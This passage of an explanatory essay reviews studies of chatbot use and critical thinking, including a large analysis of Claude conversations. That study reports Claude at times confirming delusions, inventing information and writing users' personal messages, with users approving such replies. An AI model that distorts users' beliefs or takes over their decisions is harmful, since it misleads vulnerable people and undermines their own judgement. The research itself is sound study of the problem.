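Suppose 200 people take a critical-thinking test before chatbots exist. Half of them enjoy working things out and score 70. The other half find it tiresome and score 50. When chatbots arrive, 80 of the people who find thinking tiresome and 20 of those who enjoy it start using one every day. A year later everyone retakes the test, and nobody's score has changed.

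| | People scoring 70 | People scoring 50 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily users | 20 | 80 | 54 |
| Everyone else | 80 | 20 | 66 |

Daily users are 12 points behind, and the correlation between daily use and test scores is −0.6, between Gerlich's two figures. A researcher who saw only the second test could easily conclude that chatbots had damaged people's thinking. If she also had the first test, she would see that the same people were 12 points behind before they had a chatbot.

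Gerlich surveyed people only once and adjusted for their education, but the adjustment helps only to the extent that education reflects how well they used to think.

Selection can also hide harm. Suppose that 80 of the people who enjoy thinking become daily users, along with 20 of the others, and that daily use lowers each user's score by 5 points. In a survey, daily users would average 61 and everyone else 54, so chatbots would appear to help people even though they had lowered every daily user's score.

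### Confidence at work and at university

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked about particular tasks, so we can compare how the same person behaves on different ones. The team, from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, recruited 319 people who used AI at work at least once a week. Each person described three real examples of this use, rated their confidence on a five-point scale, and answered yes or no when asked if they had thought critically. They answered yes for 59 per cent of the 936 usable examples.

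Each extra point of confidence that the AI could do the task was linked to roughly half the odds of thinking critically about it, which would lower a 60 per cent chance to about 43 per cent. Each extra point of confidence people had in their own ability to do the task was linked to odds about 30 per cent higher, and confidence in judging the AI's output had a similar link. General trust in AI had no clear link to critical thinking.

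Checking less is often sensible. One person didn't think critically when using ChatGPT to make a passage sound professional, because the task was simple. Someone who trusts AI with that but double-checks its legal advice shows better judgement than someone who checks everything equally. Microsoft Research later said the survey suggested that people review AI output more thoroughly when more is at stake. That is more encouraging than the British trial of personal advice, where higher stakes seemed to make little difference.

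But people who want to check an AI's answers can't always do so. Fifty-eight of the 319 people mentioned trouble inspecting the answers, for example because they didn't know the subject. Ruth can check a chatbot's arithmetic on $250 a month, but she would find it much harder to check its theory about why her brother hasn't mentioned the loan. Others lacked time. A sales worker said they could lose their job if they missed their daily quota, which left little time to think about what the AI produced. Pressure like this could explain some of the link between heavy AI use and less thinking, because it can cause both.

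How people think may also affect their confidence. Those who check an AI's work find its mistakes and lose confidence in it, so the correlation could arise even if confidence never made anyone careless. People who generally reflect on their work were also more likely to report thinking critically when they used AI, which suggests that they already had the habit.

Workers said that AI reduced the effort of thinking in most of their examples, from 79 per cent for organising and summarising ideas to 55 per cent for evaluating them. Lee and colleagues recognise that this could mean either that AI supported people's thinking or that they thought less. Few people at work seem to treat AI as a tutor, since only 13 said they had thought critically to improve their own skills, compared with 116 who did so to avoid a bad outcome.

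*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 299 STEM students at five North American universities. Those who trusted AI and used it routinely reported less reflection, less need to understand why things work, and less critical thinking in their coursework.

To the researchers' surprise, students who enjoyed technology for its own sake, took risks readily and felt confident with computers were more prone to these effects. Previous experience with AI gave no protection. This doesn't contradict the finding about confident workers, because being good with computers differs from being good at the task. Ruth could be expert at getting what she wants from a chatbot and still have little confidence in her own understanding of her brother.

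Choudhuri and colleagues used a statistical model in which trust affects AI use, and use affects thinking habits. They estimated the strength of each link but assumed its direction, which a single survey can't test. They also suggest a "cognitive debt cycle", in which weaker habits lead students to rely on AI even more. If that is right, some of the correlation comes from weaker thinkers using AI more, as in the example of the 200 people.

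There are many more studies of older technologies than of AI. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) collected 584 papers with data, only 21 of them about AI. Those 21 relied overwhelmingly on self-report, and nearly all studied adults or university students. The review looked only for evidence of harm, so it can't be used to judge how common benefits are.

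### What people hand over to Claude

Conversation records contain what people typed, so they don't rely on self-report. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Some of the researchers worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude.

The researchers looked for conversations in which users might be letting the AI decide what they believed, valued or did. First, a small AI model removed conversations where this was hardly an issue, such as purely technical ones. A more capable model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Software grouped and summarised similar cases so that no researcher had to read anyone's conversation. The table shows how common severe cases were, according to Anthropic's own summary of the study.

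| What the user may hand over | What counts as severe | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Values | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user leaves many decisions to Claude, in several areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases, such as asking "should I send this now?", made up between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type.

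These rates are rough. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95 per cent of the AI's grades were within one level of a human's. But there were only four levels, so a grader that called every conversation mild would be within one level on all but the severe cases. The agreement figure therefore doesn't show how many of the conversations the AI graded severe were actually severe.

The differences between topics are more convincing because they are large. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were graded moderate or severe on at least one of the three, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. Ruth's problem is close to typical. The beliefs Claude risked distorting were most often about what another person was thinking or feeling. When users handed over actions, Claude most often wrote them a complete message, and the most common subject was a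 personal relationship.

The grades describe only the potential for harm, since a message that Claude writes for Ruth might express exactly what she wanted to say. Like the records of students' requests in the Maryland trial, these conversations rarely show what happened afterwards. Users seemed to have adopted a false belief in about 1 in 2,100 conversations, and to have acted against their own values in about 1 in 5,600. Some had sent messages that Claude wrote and regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, since few people return to the same conversation to report how things went.

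Sharma and colleagues also couldn't follow users from one conversation to the next, so they don't know how many people are affected. Suppose everyone has ten conversations about relationships, and 8 per cent of these conversations are moderate or severe. If some users have only such conversations and the rest have none, 8 per cent of people are affected. If such conversations occur at random, 57 per cent of people have at least one. The first case would call for helping a small group of users, and the second for changing the product.

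### Approval until something goes wrong

Claude's users can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or down. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got more approval than average. Approval was below average when users seemed to have acted on Claude's moral judgements or scripts, but above average when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

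This adds to the evidence from experiments that users' approval is a poor guide, because these people had real problems and chose what to ask. It doesn't show that they prefer to hand over their judgement, since nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. People who rate replies may also differ from other users.

Companies often train chatbots with a preference model, which predicts what replies people will like. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 prompts written to get Claude to take over the user's decisions. Choosing the replies the preference model scored highest neither reduced nor substantially increased the share that took over. So this kind of training may not make the problem much worse, but a company that wants its chatbot to leave decisions to users will have to train it specifically to do that.

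Potentially harmful conversations became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025. Users may have grown more willing to discuss personal troubles. Or Claude may have made fewer simple mistakes for people to complain about, so personal conversations became a larger share of those rated. Sharma and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations.

### People whom trials rarely reach

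At Claude's average rate, a trial in which 2,000 people each had one conversation would be expected to produce only one or two severe cases of distorted belief, too few to learn from. Sharma and colleagues calculate that the same rate would mean 76,000 cases a day across 100 million daily conversations. Everyday use also involves higher stakes than any experimenter could arrange. Some users seemed to have ended relationships or moved home because of beliefs that Claude had encouraged.

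The records also give the best indication of who is most exposed. About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as abuse, bereavement or thoughts of suicide, and these were much more likely to be graded moderate or severe for handing over judgement. The same AI graded both vulnerability and handing over judgement from the same text, so a dramatic conversation may have scored high on both. People in trouble also have more reason to seek help from a chatbot, so the crisis may cause their reliance on it.

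A smaller group seemed unable to manage ordinary life without Claude, and some asked it whether to shower or eat first. About a quarter of users with moderate or severe reliance had no working support from other people, so advice to discuss a decision with a friend would be little use to them.

Sharma and colleagues think safety should come before independence for someone in a crisis. A questioning tutor could do harm by asking such a person to examine her reasoning when she needs a doctor or somewhere safe to sleep. Few people in a crisis are likely to sign up for an experiment, so a tutor could do well in every trial and still be wrong for the people who rely on AI most.
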